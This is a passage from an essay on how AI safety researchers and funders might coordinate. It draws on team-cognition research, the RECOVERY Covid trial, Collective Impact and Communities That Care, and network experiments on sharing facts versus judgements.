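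Applying findings about teams to rival organisations is a bigger step. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) lists places where researchers have studied team cognition, including cockpits, board rooms, nuclear power plants and locker rooms. People in those places mostly want the same result and have someone who can settle an argument. A co-pilot who learns that the captain is tired can take over some of the work, which helps both of them land safely.

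If one AI company learns that another's best safety researcher is unhappy, it may offer that researcher a job. Two nonprofits that apply to the same funder have a milder version of this problem. Each may gain from knowing which experiments the other has tried, but has a reason to keep its next grant proposal private. The team studies probably apply best to people who already work together across organisations, such as the staff of several government institutes running a joint test.

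### Small trials and a large one

During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors around the world tested treatments urgently, with little coordination. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed the trials in *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* (2021) and found that only about 5% of trial arms, the groups of patients receiving a particular treatment, were in randomized trials large enough to give a clear answer. Many trials tested the same few drugs, including the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine.

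Britain did much better with RECOVERY, a trial that began in March 2020. It used one simple set of rules in 176 hospital organisations, compared several drugs with the usual care at the same time, and counted how many patients died within 28 days. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the patients given it, 22.9% died, compared with 25.7% of those who weren't. The trial also found that hydroxychloroquine didn't help.

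A small trial would probably have missed the benefit of dexamethasone. With 100 patients in each group, chance typically changes the difference in death rates by about six percentage points, while the real difference was less than three. About one such trial in three would have found more deaths among the patients who got the drug. RECOVERY compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 on usual care, so chance typically changed the difference by only about one point.

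Twenty of the small trials could have given almost as clear an answer as one large trial if they had all assigned patients at random, recorded the same outcomes and pooled their data, so overlap was not what made them useless. Doctors could disagree about which drug would work as long as they agreed on how to test it. RECOVERY tested treatments that its organisers had very different hopes for. The World Health Organization ran another large trial, Solidarity, which also found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine.

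This would be hard to copy in AI safety. Nearly all of the British hospitals belonged to one health service, and the country's chief medical officers urged doctors to put patients into the national trials. Nobody can exert similar pressure on AI companies and universities. Doctors could also agree on what counted as a death, whereas AI safety tests with the same purpose have given opposite results. Still, several groups could test different safeguards on the same models with the same attacks, without having to agree on which safeguard would work best.

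### Charities with a common agenda

Charities have tried a broader kind of coordination. In *Collective Impact* (2011), John Kania and Mark Kramer argued that large social problems need organisations to adopt a common agenda, measure their results in the same way, fit their activities together and keep talking to each other. They said a separate "backbone" organisation should manage this work. Their main example was Strive, a partnership of schools, charities, businesses and officials that worked on education in and around Cincinnati.

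Kania and Kramer reported that 34 of Strive's 53 measures of success had improved, but about 27 would have improved by chance if each had been equally likely to go up or down. School results also tend to rise and fall together, and they may have been improving in other cities too.

In the largest evaluation, *When Collective Impact Has an Impact* (2018), the evaluation firms Spark Policy Institute and ORS Impact studied 25 established programmes in the United States and Canada, eight of them closely. They concluded that the approach had contributed, alongside other causes, to better results for the people the programmes served. But they had no comparison group of similar towns without a programme, and because they studied established programmes, we can learn little from their work about the ones that fell apart early.

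Better evidence comes from a related approach called Communities That Care. Local coalitions survey teenagers, agree on the most serious problems and choose from programmes that have already passed tests. J. David Hawkins and colleagues randomly assigned 24 American towns to use this approach or carry on as before. By about age 14, children in the towns that used it were less likely to have started drinking, smoking or breaking the law.

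This is good evidence that coordination can help, though it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the shared survey and how much from the tested programmes. A coalition that agreed on its priorities but chose programmes that didn't work would presumably have achieved much less. AI safety has few methods that have been tested and found to work, so agreeing on priorities may help it less.

### What to share and what to keep apart

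Much of this evidence would fit a rule that researchers and funders share facts, such as who is working on what and which experiments failed, but form their own judgements about what is promising. Independent judgements are valuable. If five funders each have a 70% chance of judging a project correctly and decide independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time, compared with 70% if four of them copy the first.

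In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2014) came close to testing this rule. Their 417 participants played a game in groups of 16, trying to work out who was planning a terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. Players could search for clues, pass them on and look at their neighbours' theories. In some networks, each player's contacts were also connected to each other, forming tight clusters.

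Tightly clustered groups repeated fewer searches, so they found more facts. They also copied each other's theories more and came up with fewer different ones. This is what the rule predicts. But the clustered groups also solved the most problems, so in this game the extra facts mattered more than the smaller range of theories. Players could always see their neighbours' theories, so the experiment didn't test how a group would do if it shared facts but hid its theories.

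Zollman's model is a more serious challenge to the rule because his researchers share only their test results, not their opinions of the new treatment, and the results alone are enough to make them all give up on it. Failed experiments are among the most useful things to share, since they can save another group months of work, but a short note that a method "didn't work" could also lead others to abandon a good idea. The 1954 ulcer study would have done less harm if its readers had paid more attention to the stain. A useful report of a failure includes the size of the experiment, exactly what the researchers tried, and what might still work.

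A list of who is working on what also shows which approaches other researchers have judged worthwhile. If a newcomer sees that 30 groups study interpretability and two study debate, she may decide that debate is neglected, or that the 30 groups must have good reasons for their choice. Kitcher's prize-seekers would choose debate, while people who copy the majority would choose interpretability. Listing each group's reasons for its approach would help her decide between the two.

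Sharing judgements can sometimes help a group. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), people estimated quantities, then revised their answers after seeing other people's. Their answers became more alike, but where everyone had equal influence, the group's estimate also became more accurate. When a few central people had most of the influence, the group's estimate was more likely to get worse. An open discussion among ten small funders is therefore less worrying than one in which nine funders wait to hear what the largest one thinks.

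When people share information may matter as much as what they share. Evaluators in the S-process make their own assessments, then read each other's notes and revise those assessments, which lets them correct mistakes without all starting from the same opinion. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* cites work by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer in which groups that communicated only from time to time outperformed groups in constant contact, because the breaks let people explore independently. Research groups working on a hard, open question might therefore do better to meet every few months than to follow each other's progress every day, but a company that finds a way past a common safeguard should tell the others immediately.
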